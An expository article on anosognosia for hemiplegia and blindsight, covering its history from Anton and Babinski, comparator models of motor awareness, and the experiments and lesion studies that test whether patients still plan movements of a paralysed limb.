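# Anosognosia, blindsight and failure monitors that break with what they monitor

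## Ability, self-assessment and the ways a monitor can fail

Anosognosia is a condition in which brain damage or disease makes a person unaware of a deficit or leads them to deny it. Neurologists use the term most often for stroke patients with hemiplegia (paralysis of one side of the body, opposite the damaged half of the brain) who say they can move the paralysed limbs. Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro (2025), in *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, list memory loss, blindness, the symptoms of Parkinson's disease and social difficulties among the other deficits that patients can fail to notice. A person with several deficits may be unaware of one and describe the rest accurately.

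The French neurologist Joseph Babinski (1914) named anosognosia in *Contribution to the study of the mental disorders in hemiplegia*, after seeing two women with paralysis of the left side. Phelps (2014) retells both cases in *Blind to Their Blindness*, a history of the diagnosis. The second woman had an excellent memory and lively conversation. When Babinski asked her to raise her left arm, she fell silent and then said, "There, it's done," although the arm had not moved.

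A patient known as DB shows the opposite pattern. In 1973 surgeons removed a malformation of blood vessels from the back of his right hemisphere, along with what they thought was most of the primary visual cortex on that side, the first area of cortex to process signals from the eyes. The operation left him blind in the left half of his visual field (Trevethan, Sahraie and Weiskrantz, 2007, *Can blindsight be superior to ‘sighted-sight’?*). The psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues flashed lights in that half and asked DB to guess where they were. His eye movements matched the positions only weakly. He was much more accurate when he pointed. According to the review *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account*, his finger landed close to the target, especially when the target was large. Humphrey, a former student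 of Weiskrantz, recalls in *Phenomenal consciousness* (2025) that DB protested at having to guess and was more surprised than anyone by his success. Weiskrantz named the ability blindsight, meaning that a person with visual cortex damage responds better than chance to visual stimuli they report not seeing.

### Denial, indifference and confabulation

In everyday speech, a person "in denial" has taken in a painful fact but pushes it away, which requires no brain damage. In 1950 Edwin Weinstein and Robert Kahn argued that anosognosia is partly a defence of this kind. On their account, it expresses a drive to be well and appears when a brain lesion, some clouding of consciousness and a certain earlier personality occur together. Viader objects in *Un siècle après Babinski, faut-il toujours parler d'anosognosie ?* that many patients are fully alert and have no psychological history that would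 explain their anosognosia.

A wish to be well also explains the pattern of denial poorly. Beccherle and colleagues describe patients who admit that a leg is paralysed but deny that an arm is, and such a wish gives them no obvious reason to concede the leg. The same patients may answer correctly and then deny the paralysis a few moments later. This fluctuation is harder to interpret, because a wavering motive and an intermittent fault would look much alike. Emotion may still contribute to the belief in some patients, even if it does not cause the condition.

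Babinski also coined the word "anosodiaphoria" on the same occasion, for indifference to a deficit that the patient admits. He had seen people with hemiplegia who knew they were paralysed but treated it as "a minor inconvenience".

Confabulation means sincerely producing false statements or memories, often when the speaker lacks the real information. It overlaps with anosognosia. A patient who says "There, it's done" without having moved is confabulating a movement, and one who explains a motionless arm by saying it is tired may be confabulating too. But people also confabulate about matters unrelated to a deficit, such as what they did yesterday, and anosognosia can occur without any false story. Babinski's other patient never claimed to have moved. When he asked her to lift her arm, she stayed silent, as if he had spoken to someone else, and he noted no confabulation.

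### From Anton to Babinski

Physicians had met such patients before 1914. Gainotti, in *History of Anosognosia*, credits Constantin von Monakow (1885) and Jules Dejerine and his colleague Vialet (1893) with the first descriptions of people who were blind from damage to the cortex and did not know it. They mentioned the unawareness as one detail among others. Gabriel Anton, a psychiatrist in Graz, treated it as a symptom in its own right during the 1890s, in reports on patients who were blind, deaf or paralysed. One woman lost her sight completely within a month of entering his clinic and would concede only that "one sees better in youth". Anton described such patients as "mentally blind to their blindness". He attributed the unawareness to damage in a particular region of the brain and ruled out general confusion and hysteria, although he admitted that his patients resembled hysterical patients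 who took no notice of a numb or paralysed side. He also observed that some patients unaware of their hemiplegia had lost the sensation of movement, a clue that later theorists returned to.

Babinski presented his two patients to the Société de Neurologie in Paris on 11 June 1914. He seems not to have known Anton's work. Several colleagues in the audience said they had seen similar patients but had never presented them. According to Viader, Babinski's contribution was therefore to recognise the phenomenon as distinct and to name it. He left open whether the unawareness was real or feigned, and whether it occurred only with damage to the right hemisphere.

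Babinski had good reason to worry about feigning. He had spent years separating hysteria from organic disease, and his best tool was a foot reflex that changes when the nervous system is damaged. Phelps points out that no reflex could establish whether a patient's ignorance of her paralysis was sincere. The two women gave mixed signs. One sometimes complained of pain in her left shoulder. The other overheard doctors discussing electrical treatment for her limbs and asked why they wanted it, since she was not paralysed, yet she also teased Babinski that his science was powerless this time. He suspected that both had some vague notion of their illness. Researchers now use the term "implicit awareness" for behaviour or reactions that reflect a deficit the person denies in words.

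### Ability against report

What a person can do and what the person says about it are separate facts, and they combine in four ways.

| | Person reports the ability | Person denies the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Ability present | A sighted person who says that she can see | Blindsight, as in DB |
| Ability absent | Anosognosia, as in the woman who said that she had raised her arm | A paralysed person who knows it, with concern or (in anosodiaphoria) without |

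In engineering terms, anosognosia resembles a missed failure and blindsight resembles a false alarm. Weiskrantz (1996), in *Blindsight revisited*, treats blindsight such as DB's as one instance of residual ability without explicit knowledge, which researchers have found in nearly every syndrome that neuropsychologists study.

The table simplifies these cases. DB's denial may accurately describe his experience, but he fails to recognise that visual information is guiding his finger. Even that reading is open to dispute, and *Seeing without Seeing?* examines whether blindsight is unconscious vision or very poor conscious vision.

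Patients also vary in how readily they acknowledge a deficit. A widely used 1986 scale by Edoardo Bisiach and colleagues scores patients 0 if they mention their paralysis when asked a general question about complaints, 1 if they mention it when asked about limb strength, 2 if they admit it only after an examiner demonstrates it, and 3 if they never admit it. Estimates of how common anosognosia is depend heavily on where researchers draw the line and how they ask. Beccherle and colleagues give estimates from 15% to 54% for anosognosia for hemiplegia. Spoken interviews also miss patients whose damage, usually in the left hemisphere, has impaired their language. Using a picture-based test, one group found signs of anosognosia in 40% of 33 patients with left-hemisphere damage, so the answer to Babinski's question about the right hemisphere is less clear than clinicians long assumed.

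### What a double dissociation shows

Someone who is blind from cortical damage and knows they are blind has lost an ability but still judges it accurately, while DB has kept an ability but no longer judges it accurately. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation, in which one patient has deficit A without B and another has B without A. It suggests that having an ability and judging it accurately depend on partly separate processes.

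A dissociation in one direction is weaker evidence than one in both directions. Some patients acknowledge a paralysed leg but not a paralysed arm, perhaps because the leg is easier to notice. Someone who tries to stand will fall, while a paralysed arm can lie in the lap all day. A single, weakened, general-purpose monitor would then detect the paralysis in the leg and miss it in the arm. The reverse pattern is rarer, according to Beccherle and colleagues, but it is hard to explain this way, because one weakened monitor should not find the leg easier in one patient and harder in the next. It suggests that monitoring of the two limbs is partly separate. It also counts against the view of the neurologist Pierre Marie, who took part in the 1914 discussion, that anosognosia is a general psychological phenomenon.

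The inference has limits. The two patients may differ in ways unrelated to the processes in question. For example, one may have fallen several times while the other never left bed. A researcher who tests enough patients with unreliable tests will also find some crossed pairs by chance. Even a genuine double dissociation doesn't show how much the two processes share. Processes that can fail separately may still depend on something in common and fail together without it, just as two engines stop when their shared fuel tank runs dry.

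Experiments on healthy people support the same partial separation. *The neurological implications of metacognition* (Hulbig, 2026) reviews studies in which magnetic stimulation disrupted the lateral prefrontal cortex, at the side of the front of the brain. People became worse at judging their own performance, but their performance did not decline. This is a dissociation in only one direction, but the researchers produced it deliberately, which removes some of the doubts about comparing two injured people.

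### Four places where monitoring can break

A monitor is a process, in a brain or a machine, that is meant to detect when another process has failed. One common design is the comparator, which compares the predicted result of an action with the sensed result and signals a mismatch. Someone who presses a light switch expects the room to brighten. If it stays dark, the mismatch reveals the fault even though the dead bulb sends no signal. For a movement, the brain can predict the result from its own motor command and sense the actual result through the eyes, skin, muscles and joints. Memory allows a similar comparison. In a model by Robin Morris and Daniel Mograbi, a present lapse (forgetting one's keys) is compared with stored knowledge about oneself (normally I do not forget them).

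A monitor may never receive evidence of the outcome. A stroke that paralyses an arm often removes feeling from it too, so the patient can't feel that it isn't moving. The neurologist David Levine argued in 1990 that this loss is easy to overlook, because people notice a sensation at once but have to infer its absence. Damage to the sense concerned, or a general drop in alertness, can prevent this inference. Viader notes that the theory covers hemiplegia only where sensory loss is severe. Missing evidence doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because many patients go on denying the paralysis after watching themselves fail to move.

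A monitor can also fail because it has nothing to compare the evidence with. Someone who is not trying to move an arm will not be surprised that it lies still. In 1994, Michael Gold, Kenneth Heilman and colleagues proposed that people discover a paralysis through the mismatch between intending to move and observing no movement. On this account, the mismatch never occurs in anosognosia because information from the motor areas fails to reach the areas that process bodily sensation. The main dispute between rival accounts of unnoticed paralysis is whether patients still form the intention to move.

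Even when the expectation forms and the evidence arrives, the comparison between them may be damaged. The patient then plans a movement and receives signs that it did not happen, but the comparison produces no mismatch signal. In the Cognitive Awareness Model, as Hulbig summarises it, anosognosia results from this kind of comparator failure, possibly with an emotional contribution. One candidate site for the movement comparator is the premotor cortex, which lies in front of the primary motor cortex and helps to plan and program movements.

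Finally, an error signal may arise without changing what the person believes or says. Susan McGlynn and Daniel Schacter suggested in 1989 that separate modules for functions such as movement and memory feed a shared system for conscious awareness. A break in one connection could then keep a module's signal from reaching awareness, though the signal might still appear in some other form. People with sudden, temporary amnesia often deny any memory problem but are anxious and low in mood. Patients who deny their paralysis but act as if they knew they could not move the arm fit the same description, and perhaps the woman who teased Babinski does too.

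These faults can coexist, and two patients who give the same answer at the bedside may have different ones.

### Common-cause failure

An ability and its monitor can fail together through what engineers call a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables both a system and the monitor or backup meant to catch its failure. For example, a short circuit in a house's wiring can start a fire and also cut power to a smoke alarm that runs on that wiring.

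A single stroke could remove both the ability to move and awareness of the loss in several ways. The same tissue might both produce movement and check it, in which case damage that removes the ability should also remove awareness of the loss. Neighbouring areas might do the two jobs separately and lose their blood supply when one artery is blocked. A smaller lesion could then cause one deficit without the other. Or the monitor might survive intact but no longer receive the signals it needs from the damaged area, and another source of evidence might then restore awareness. Two unrelated injuries, one to the ability and one to the monitor, would leave a patient just as unaware, but the deficits would have occurred together by coincidence rather than from a common cause.

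Paralysis does not always cause unawareness, since even the highest estimate puts unawareness at 54% of patients. Researchers have to determine case by case when damage to an ability also disables the means of noticing its loss, and how. The same question applies to machines. A robot's failure detector may use the same camera that steers the robot, and a language model asked whether someone has degraded it has to answer using the degraded network.

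## Denial of paralysis: do patients still plan the movement?

Anosognosia for hemiplegia can stay hidden until an examiner asks about the arm. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* describes a patient, CR, who never brought up her paralysed left side. When questioned, she said her left arm moved without any problem. When the examiner asked her to move it, she tried, and after a few seconds seemed satisfied. Other patients do nothing, or lift the healthy right arm without noticing the substitution.

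CR behaved as if she had tried to move and believed she had succeeded. A patient who does nothing may never have intended to move, in which case the arm's stillness would not contradict any expectation.

Examiners usually look for the condition with a short interview. Beccherle and colleagues describe a version that Anna Berti and her colleagues introduced in 1996, in which the examiner asks why the patient is in hospital, how the left arm is and whether it can move. If the patient denies any weakness, the examiner asks them to touch the examiner's hand with their left hand, and then asks whether they did it. On the 0 to 3 Bisiach scale, a score of 2 means the patient admits the weakness only after a demonstration, and a score of 3 means they never admit it. Researchers commonly count both scores as anosognosia, and scores of 0 and 1 as awareness. Cocchini, Scandola and colleagues use this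 cut-off in *The 'healthy side' of anosognosia for hemiplegia* (2022), and give 1.5 to patients who admit trouble with the arm but blame something else, such as an old operation.

### How common it is and how fast it fades

The most systematic figures on recovery come from Vocat, Staub and colleagues, in *Anosognosia for hemiplegia* (2010). They screened 337 patients with right-hemisphere strokes at two Swiss hospitals and found 58 testable patients with left-arm weakness. They examined as many of them as possible at about three days, one week and six months.

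| Bisiach score | About 3 days (50 patients) | About 1 week (44 patients) | About 6 months (19 patients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 57% | 89% |
| 1 | 18% | 25% | 6% |
| 2 | 14% | 11% | 0% |
| 3 | 18% | 7% | 5% |
| Anosognosia (2 or 3) | 32% | 18% | 5% |

The 5% in the last column is one patient out of 19. The columns also describe partly different groups, because only 14 patients took part in all three examinations. Some patients had regained their strength by the later dates and had little weakness left to deny, but excluding them raises the six-month figure only to 7%.

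Antoniello and Gottesman's *The Phenomenology of Acute Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* reports faster recovery. It followed 29 anosognosic patients from a New York hospital, typically first seen about a day after the stroke. Of the 22 re-examined within a week, 15 (68%) now acknowledged the paralysis. The condition may be even more common in the first minutes after a stroke. When Vocat and colleagues asked their patients to recall the onset, only 35% could describe their symptoms adequately, and 63% said they had not suspected a neurological cause. Poor memory or drowsiness could account for some of those answers.

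Timing is therefore one reason why published estimates run from 15% to 54%. The cut-off also affects the estimate, since counting a score of 1 as anosognosia would raise the three-day figure from 32% to 50%. Results also depend on what patients are asked. When Vocat's team asked the same patients at three days to rate how well they could do everyday tasks, such as combing their hair with the left hand or opening a bottle, 69% overrated themselves before trying them. Studies also choose patients differently. The Swiss team admitted people with only a slight weakness but left out those with severe confusion, who might have been the least aware. Hulbig gives a range of 10–18% for acute stroke patients with hemiparesis (weakness on one side of the body). Repeated interviews can also make recovery look faster than it is, because patients learn which answers the examiner expects.

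The speed at which patients regain awareness also limits the experiments, because most know that they are paralysed by the time they are well enough for an hour of testing. Studies therefore have only a handful of participants, some of whom have remained unaware for an unusually long time.

### From motor command to mismatch

Most theories of why these patients feel that they have moved borrow a model associated with Daniel Wolpert from research on motor control. *Motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* (Jenkinson and Fotopoulou, 2010) sets out the version that anosognosia researchers use.

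Suppose a person decides to raise the left hand by 30 centimetres. The motor areas of the brain select a command and send it towards the muscles. A copy of the command, called the efference copy, goes to a forward model, a process that predicts the sensory feedback that should follow if the muscles carry out the command. In this case, the predicted feedback is that the hand will feel and look 30 centimetres higher. The actual feedback arrives a little later from the eyes, skin, muscles and joints, and a comparator compares it with the prediction. If the hand has risen as planned, the difference is close to zero and nothing more happens. If the hand has not moved, the difference is 30 centimetres, and this mismatch produces an error signal that can correct what the person believes.

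The comparator tolerates small errors. Healthy people constantly adjust their movements without knowing it and notice an error only when it passes a threshold. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou regard anosognosia as an exaggerated form of this tolerance, in which even a complete failure to move goes undetected.

The model could also explain the feeling of having moved. Berti, Garbarini and Pia (2015), in *Action Generation, Intention, and Agency in Motor and Body Awareness Deficits*, point to experiments in which Benjamin Libet asked healthy volunteers to report when they became aware of making a movement. The reported time was 50 to 80 milliseconds before the movement began. No feedback from the movement could have reached the brain by then, so the awareness must have come from something earlier, probably the predicted feedback. Normally, when a movement fails, an error signal overrides the prediction.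 Without that signal, a person with a paralysed arm could have the ordinary experience of having moved it.

### Three accounts of the fault

Kenneth Heilman's feed-forward hypothesis, proposed in 1991, is that the patient does not form an intention to move the paralysed limb. Without a command, there would be no efference copy and no prediction of movement. The comparator would still work normally, and would correctly detect no difference because movement was neither predicted nor reported.

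Chris Frith, Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and Daniel Wolpert argued in 2000 that these patients still form the intention to move and predict the movement normally, but don't get the evidence that the arm stayed still, so the prediction goes uncorrected. The stroke may have damaged the areas that process sensation from the arm, or the patient may have spatial neglect, a failure to attend to one side of space or of the body.

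Anna Berti and her colleagues in Turin agree that patients plan the movement, but they think the damage is in the comparator itself and that neglect plays no causal part. The prediction of 30 and the report of 0 may both be available, but the patient still does not notice the difference.

| | Predicted movement | Report from the arm | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilman | None (0 cm) | No movement (0 cm) | Works, finds no difference |
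| Frith, Blakemore and Wolpert | 30 cm | Missing or ignored | Has only one value to work with |
| Berti and colleagues | 30 cm | No movement (0 cm) | Damaged, misses the difference |
| Aware patient who tries to move | 30 cm | No movement (0 cm) | Works, signals an error |

The three accounts make different predictions. If Heilman is right, a patient asked to move the paralysed arm should show no trace of a motor plan anywhere in the body, and a patient who somehow does try to move it should discover the paralysis. If the cause is instead missing feedback or a damaged comparator, traces of a plan should be present. Clear evidence of failure should then make a patient who lacks feedback recognise the paralysis, but it should do little for a patient with a damaged comparator, at least while that patient is trying to move.

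Heilman's account explains why a patient might fail to notice a paralysis, but it doesn't explain why some patients insist that they have moved. A person who formed no intention to move should have no feeling of having moved.

### Muscle recordings

Michael Gold, Heilman and two colleagues looked for a motor plan in 1994 by recording electrical activity in the large chest muscles. Both halves of the brain send signals to these muscles, so both muscles normally contract when a person uses either arm. A patient who tries to use a paralysed hand should therefore still tense them. The researchers asked one man with anosognosia to squeeze a grip-measuring device. Both chest muscles contracted when he used his good hand, but neither did when they asked him to use the affected one. Control participants contracted both muscles in both conditions. Gold's team concluded that the man had not intended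 to squeeze with the affected hand.

Two later recordings suggested that patients do still plan the movement. In 1995, Hildebrandt and Zieger tested a 59-year-old woman who denied her left-sided paralysis, and found changes in skin conductance and muscle activity in the paralysed limb when she imagined moving it or attempted tasks with it. In 2007, Berti's group recorded from the upper trapezius, a muscle at the back of the neck and shoulder that becomes active on the side of the reaching arm. They compared one anosognosic patient, one patient who was aware of being paralysed and one healthy person. All three activated the left muscle when asked to reach with the left arm, and the anosognosic patient was visibly trying.

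The results may conflict partly because the patients differed. Berti's group pointed out that, according to the clinical description, Gold's patient could squeeze the device with his affected hand. His paralysis was incomplete, so his claim that he could move the hand may have been partly true. This also casts doubt on chest muscle tension as a measure of intention, since a man who can squeeze on request can form the intention whether or not his chest muscles tense. The studies also differed in the muscle measured and the action requested, and squeezing may engage the trunk muscles less reliably than reaching. Above all, each study tested only one anosognosic patient. If some patients form intentions and others don't, all three results could be correct.

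Attempts to move have had mixed effects on awareness. In a 1997 study, John Adair and colleagues tested epilepsy patients before surgery, after an injection had briefly anaesthetised one half of the brain. Four became paralysed and unaware of it. Three of them grew more aware after trying to move the arm, and the fourth did so only after also seeing the result. In 2002, Gianna Cocchini and colleagues described a 27-year-old man with a long-standing head injury who strained to lift his left limbs and exclaimed in surprise that they were not moving, but his insight soon faded. These cases fit Heilman's claim that an attempt exposes the paralysis, and they are hard to reconcile with a completely destroyed comparator. But CR and Berti's patient also tried to move and stayed unaware of the paralysis, so a missing intention cannot explain every case.

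### The rubber hand and the handle

In *The role of motor intention in motor awareness*, Fotopoulou, Tsakiris and colleagues (2008) tried to vary patients' intention to move while controlling what they saw. They tested four hemiplegic patients with anosognosia and four without. Each patient looked at a realistic rubber hand in place of their paralysed left hand and took it for their own. In the critical condition, the experimenter told the patient to move the left hand while the rubber hand lay still. In another condition, the patient expected the experimenter to move the hand, and in a third they expected no movement. Each time, the experimenter asked, "Did your left hand move?"

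The anosognosic patients were more likely than the aware patients to say that the motionless hand had moved, but mainly when they had meant to move it themselves. When they expected someone else to move it, they correctly reported that it had stayed still. The instructions made no such difference to the aware patients.

This result is hard to reconcile with the missing-feedback account. The hand lay in the same place in every condition, so if neglect had kept the patients from seeing it, they should have made errors regardless of who was supposed to move it. The patients also noticed when another person's expected movement failed to happen, which counts against Vilayanur Ramachandran's suggestion that they have general difficulty detecting contradictions. They made errors only when their own intention was involved, as we would expect from the damaged-comparator account.

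The experiment is weaker evidence that a motor plan caused the false reports. A patient who firmly believes that the arm works has good reason to answer "yes" after being told to move it, but not when the experimenter was supposed to move it. The patient could infer from this belief that the arm moved, without planning or feeling any movement. Yes-or-no answers cannot distinguish between these explanations, and with four patients in each group, the size of the effect is uncertain.

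Paul Jenkinson, Nicola Edelstyn and Simon Ellis (2009) used a task that does not depend on what patients say about their paralysis. They showed participants pictures of a wooden handle, half pink and half yellow, at various angles, and asked which half their thumb would mostly touch if they reached out and grasped it. The participants later grasped a real handle at the same angles. Patients could not do this with their paralysed left hand, so the researchers worked out its natural grip from that of the right hand, its mirror image.

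Eight anosognosic patients, 10 aware hemiplegic patients and 22 healthy people of similar age took part. For the paralysed hand, predicted and actual grips agreed about 80% of the time in both patient groups, compared with about 50% expected from guessing between two colours. The healthy participants did better, but the two patient groups did not differ. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou, who between them helped run the handle and rubber-hand experiments, conclude that anosognosic patients can still represent movements of the paralysed arm.

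That conclusion is sound, but it is little evidence for or against Heilman's account. A person can work out how a hand would hold a handle without intending to take hold of it, as the aware patients did. The experiment rules out an inability to imagine the movement as the cause of anosognosia, but it doesn't show whether patients issue a command when asked to move.

### Drawing lines and circles

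A 2012 experiment came closer to measuring the command itself. When healthy people draw straight lines with one hand and circles with the other, the lines bulge into ovals because the motor plan for one hand interferes with the plan for the other. In *'Moving' a paralysed hand*, Garbarini, Rabuffetti and colleagues reasoned that a plan to move a paralysed hand should distort the healthy hand's movements in the same way.

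They tested three anosognosic patients, five hemiplegic patients who knew about their paralysis, 10 healthy people and two patients with motor neglect. People with motor neglect have normal strength, reflexes and sensation in a limb but seldom use it, and many researchers attribute this to damage in the circuits that generate intentions. The condition is therefore nearly the reverse of anosognosia as the Turin group describes it, in which patients still intend to move but cannot.

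Blindfolded participants drew vertical lines with the right hand in three conditions. In the first, they used the right hand alone. In the second, they were told to draw circles with the left hand at the same time. In the third, they only imagined the left hand drawing circles. Each person completed six 12-second trials per condition. A tablet recorded the right hand's movement, and the researchers calculated an "ovalization index" from how far the path spread from vertical.

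The healthy people's lines became significantly more oval when the left hand drew circles (p = 0.001). The anosognosic patients' lines also became significantly more oval (p = 0.004), although their left hands did not move, and the effect was significant in each of the three individually. There was no reliable difference between the two groups. None of the five aware patients or the two with motor neglect showed the effect. Imagining the circles produced no reliable distortion in any group. On a scale from 0 (absent) to 4 (very good), the anosognosic patients rated the circles they supposedly drew with the left hand 3, 4 and 4, while the examiner gave 0 each time.

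Beccherle and colleagues describe the left-hand movement in this task as merely imagined, but the distortion appeared only when the researchers asked for a real movement, not in the imagery condition. This difference between imagining a movement and trying to make it also explains why success in the handle task is weak evidence of intention.

For these three patients, the distortion is good evidence against Heilman's account. It does not distinguish between the other two accounts, which both assume an intact plan, but the patients' clinical details help a little. One patient had severe loss of touch and position sense in the left arm, so missing feedback could explain that patient's error. Another had normal position sense and did not neglect the left side of the body, yet gave the non-existent circles the top score. Even blindfolded, that patient probably had some evidence that the arm was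 still, although a bedside test cannot show that the brain was using this evidence while the patient drew.

Sensory loss still seems to contribute in many cases. Vocat and colleagues found that loss of position sense was the strongest predictor of anosognosia at three days, while neglect and disorientation mattered more at one week. Patients with both sensory loss and neglect were anosognosic more often than patients with one or neither. A few patients had the deficits without anosognosia, or the reverse. According to *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes*, only about half of anosognosic patients neglect one side of the space around them, and about a third neglect one side of the body. Missing feedback may therefore make the paralysis harder to discover without being necessary for the denial.

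### Had the aware patients stopped trying?

Garbarini's team found the distortion in patients who denied their paralysis but not in patients who admitted it. The patients who admitted it may not have tried to draw with the hand they knew was paralysed, so the difference doesn't show that an intact plan produces the denial. The researchers acknowledge this possibility. They add that all five aware patients had been paralysed for weeks, long enough for their motor systems to have "learned" the paralysis.

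The time since the stroke cannot by itself explain the difference, because it was similar in both groups (25 to 60 days for the aware patients and 28 to 62 days for the anosognosic patients). Unlike the anosognosic patients, the aware patients had known during those weeks that they were paralysed, which gave them good reason to stop trying to move the hand. This explanation fits an earlier study, from 1998, in which Elizabeth Franz and Ramachandran found the drawing distortion in amputees who vividly felt that they could move a phantom limb, but not in amputees whose arm had been paralysed long before they lost it.

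The aware patient in Berti's 2007 muscle study, however, did activate the left shoulder when asked to reach, so patients who know they are paralyzed sometimes still try to move. The five aware patients in the drawing study may have been able to plan the circles but not tried, or they may have lost the ability to plan them. The experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities because the researchers did not independently check whether anyone was trying.

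A study of another delusion suggests that a false belief about whose hand is moving can set off a motor plan. Garbarini and Pia (2013), in *Bimanual coupling paradigm as an effective tool to investigate productive behaviors*, describe hemiplegic patients who normally acknowledge their paralysis but mistake an examiner's left hand for their own when it lies beside their left arm. When the examiner's hand drew circles in that position, the lines that the patients drew with their right hands became oval, and the patients said that they had drawn the circles themselves. When the examiner sat opposite and drew circles, the patients recognised the hand as someone else's. Healthy people and other hemiplegic patients showed no distortion when they watched, so seeing a circling hand was not enough to cause it.

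The same could be true of anosognosia. A patient who believes for some other reason that the arm works will try to use it, and the attempt will distort the lines. The drawing study therefore shows that some patients plan movements of a paralysed hand, but it does not show that the plan causes their belief, and it gives no direct evidence of a damaged comparator. On Berti's account, an aware patient who tries to move forms the same plan as an anosognosic patient and differs only in detecting the failure. The best comparison would be with aware patients in the first days after a stroke, with muscle recordings to confirm that they were trying to move. If their lines also became oval, both groups would be planning the movement, and the difference between them would have to lie in the feedback, the comparison or what happens after the comparison.

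### Where a missing intention does seem to matter

Heilman's mechanism may describe motor neglect better than it describes denial of paralysis. In *Dissociations and similarities in motor intention and motor awareness* (2013), Garbarini, Piedimonte and colleagues gave eight patients with right-hemisphere damage 16 two-handed tasks, such as clapping and opening a bottle. Two patients had anosognosia for hemiplegia, two were hemiplegic but aware of it, two had motor and spatial neglect, and two had only spatial neglect. The patients with motor neglect often did not use the left hand and, like the anosognosic patients, overrated what it had done.

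The aware hemiplegic patients found ways to work with one hand, such as gripping the bottle between their legs. The anosognosic patients and those with motor neglect twisted the cap with the right hand as if the left were holding the bottle. When the examiner urged patients to use the left hand, only those with motor neglect moved it more. The researchers suggest that two different faults can lead to similar unawareness. A patient who never attempts a movement cannot discover that it is missing, while a patient with a damaged comparator attempts it and doesn't notice the failure. With two patients per group this is a hypothesis, but it would explain how Heilman could be right about the mechanism and wrong about where it usually operates.

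### Later tests

The Turin group has since found interference in timing as well as shape. When a healthy person reaches for a near, large target with one hand while aiming the other at a far, small one, the hand with the easier target slows down. Garbarini and Pia report that anosognosic patients showed the same slowing when they were supposed to be aiming the paralysed hand at the harder target, and that aware patients did not. Berti and colleagues mention a similar effect on how wide the healthy hand opens to grasp an object. These results make it less likely that the ovals three patients drew were due to chance. However, the problem with the aware patients applies here too, and the results come from the laboratory that proposed the damaged-comparator account.

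The healthy arm allows a more direct test of the comparator, because it can move and an experimenter can falsify the feedback. Cocchini and colleagues describe a 2010 study by Catherine Preston and colleagues in which one anosognosic patient reached with the good arm and had some difficulty noticing when the researchers altered what the patient saw. In the experiment by Cocchini's group, 16 patients with right-hemisphere damage watched an examiner's hand in a mirror, positioned to look like their own. They heard a command, which the hand then either followed or did not. When the apparent right hand did something else, the less aware patients gave mildly distorted ratings of how far they had anticipated and controlled the action. Damage to a comparator serving both arms might produce this result. But the sense of control over both limbs also varied with the severity of the paralysis, and the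 researchers think patients may be compensating for the paralyzed arm in a way that has little to do with awareness.

Antoniello and Gottesman's study of 29 patients, which examined what patients did as well as what they said, is the largest challenge to any single explanation. When asked to grab the examiner's hand with the left hand, only 10 patients (34%) visibly strained to reach it by bending the trunk. Nine (31%) turned to the right hand when asked about the left, or moved the right hand instead. The 34% is a minimum, since muscle recordings might have detected efforts too slight to see, but it is enough to show that a lack of intention cannot be the general rule.

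Their patients' answers are also hard to explain with theories that attribute the denial to a false feeling of movement. After the one-handed request, nine patients (31%) claimed to have moved and 13 (45%) admitted that they had not. The rest were silent or said something irrelevant. When the examiner asked 24 of the patients to raise both arms, half claimed that the left arm had moved. Few could describe any sensation of movement. The researchers retested 10 of the patients who had claimed to move on a later day, and six changed their answer. Garbarini and Pia accept that not all anosognosic patients experience illusory movements. They expect the drawing distortion only in those who do, but their experiments had not tested this prediction.

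The 13 patients who admitted that they had failed to move the arm had the relevant information at that moment, whether from a comparator or from looking at the arm, but they went on denying that they were paralysed. Conversely, four of the 15 patients who came to acknowledge their paralysis within the week still claimed to have moved the arm when asked to try.

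## Denial of paralysis: does one brain area both move the hand and notice that it stopped?

If some patients don't notice their paralysis because a comparator is damaged, that comparator may be in the tissue that plans movement or in a separate area that the same stroke can damage.

Berti, Bottini and colleagues (2005), in *Shared Cortical Anatomy for Motor Awareness and Motor Control*, suggested that the brain may monitor a function within the same network that carries it out. They mapped the damage in patients with right-hemisphere lesions and left-sided paralysis, some of whom insisted that they could move. Denial was associated with damage to areas that program movements, particularly Brodmann areas 6 and 44 in the premotor cortex. It was also associated with damage to the primary motor cortex (area 4) and the somatosensory cortex, which receives signals about touch and limb position.

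Patients who claim to have moved must still form some plan to move, so part of the motor system must survive. Berti said in *Discovering That Denial of Paralysis Is Not Just a Problem of the Mind*, a newspaper article on the study, that denial seems to arise when the stroke largely spares the supplementary motor area, a related region that helps to start voluntary movements. The patient could then plan a movement there while the damaged premotor cortex failed to register that no movement had followed.

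### Premotor cortex or insula?

In the same year, Hans-Otto Karnath and two colleagues reached a different answer. They compared 14 patients who denied their paralysis or severe weakness with 13 who did not. The two groups had similar weakness, sensory loss, spatial neglect and lesion size. Damage to the right posterior insula, the back part of a fold of cortex hidden beneath the frontal and temporal lobes, best distinguished the groups.

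Karnath and Baier, in *Anosognosia for hemiparesis and hemiplegia*, attribute the disagreement to the comparison group in the Turin study. Berti's team compared 17 patients who had both denial and neglect with 12 who had neglect alone. Most of those 12 had damage deep in the brain, although neglect more often follows damage to the cortex. Subtracting the second group's lesions from the first's would therefore leave cortical areas involved in neglect as well as any involved in denial.

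The objection is fair, but Berti's hypothesis predicts the same contrast. A deep lesion can cut the pathway from the cortex to the muscles and leave the premotor cortex intact, so the arm would be paralysed and the monitor would still work. Patients with deep lesions should then tend to know that they are paralysed. The 2005 comparison cannot separate this explanation from Karnath and Baier's.

The evidence for the insula has a similar problem because it does not separate denying weakness from feeling that a limb is not one's own. In 2008, Baier and Karnath examined 79 people with right-hemisphere strokes, about 15% of whom denied their weakness. All but one of the deniers also felt that the weak limb was not their own, and some said it belonged to their wife or the examiner. Damage to the posterior insula was again more common in 11 patients with both symptoms than in 11 similar patients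 with neither. Baier and Karnath concluded that the insula contributes both to the sense of owning a limb and to awareness of its movements. But because the 11 patients had both symptoms, the comparison cannot show which one the insula damage explains. Neither of the 2005 studies reported whether its patients felt that their limbs were their own.

The insula and premotor areas may both be involved in denial of paralysis. In the Swiss patients whom Vocat and colleagues followed, damage to the insula and nearby deep structures was most distinctive of those with denial, both at three days and at one week. At one week, denial was also associated with damage to premotor areas, the junction of the parietal and temporal lobes, and the region around the amygdala and hippocampus.

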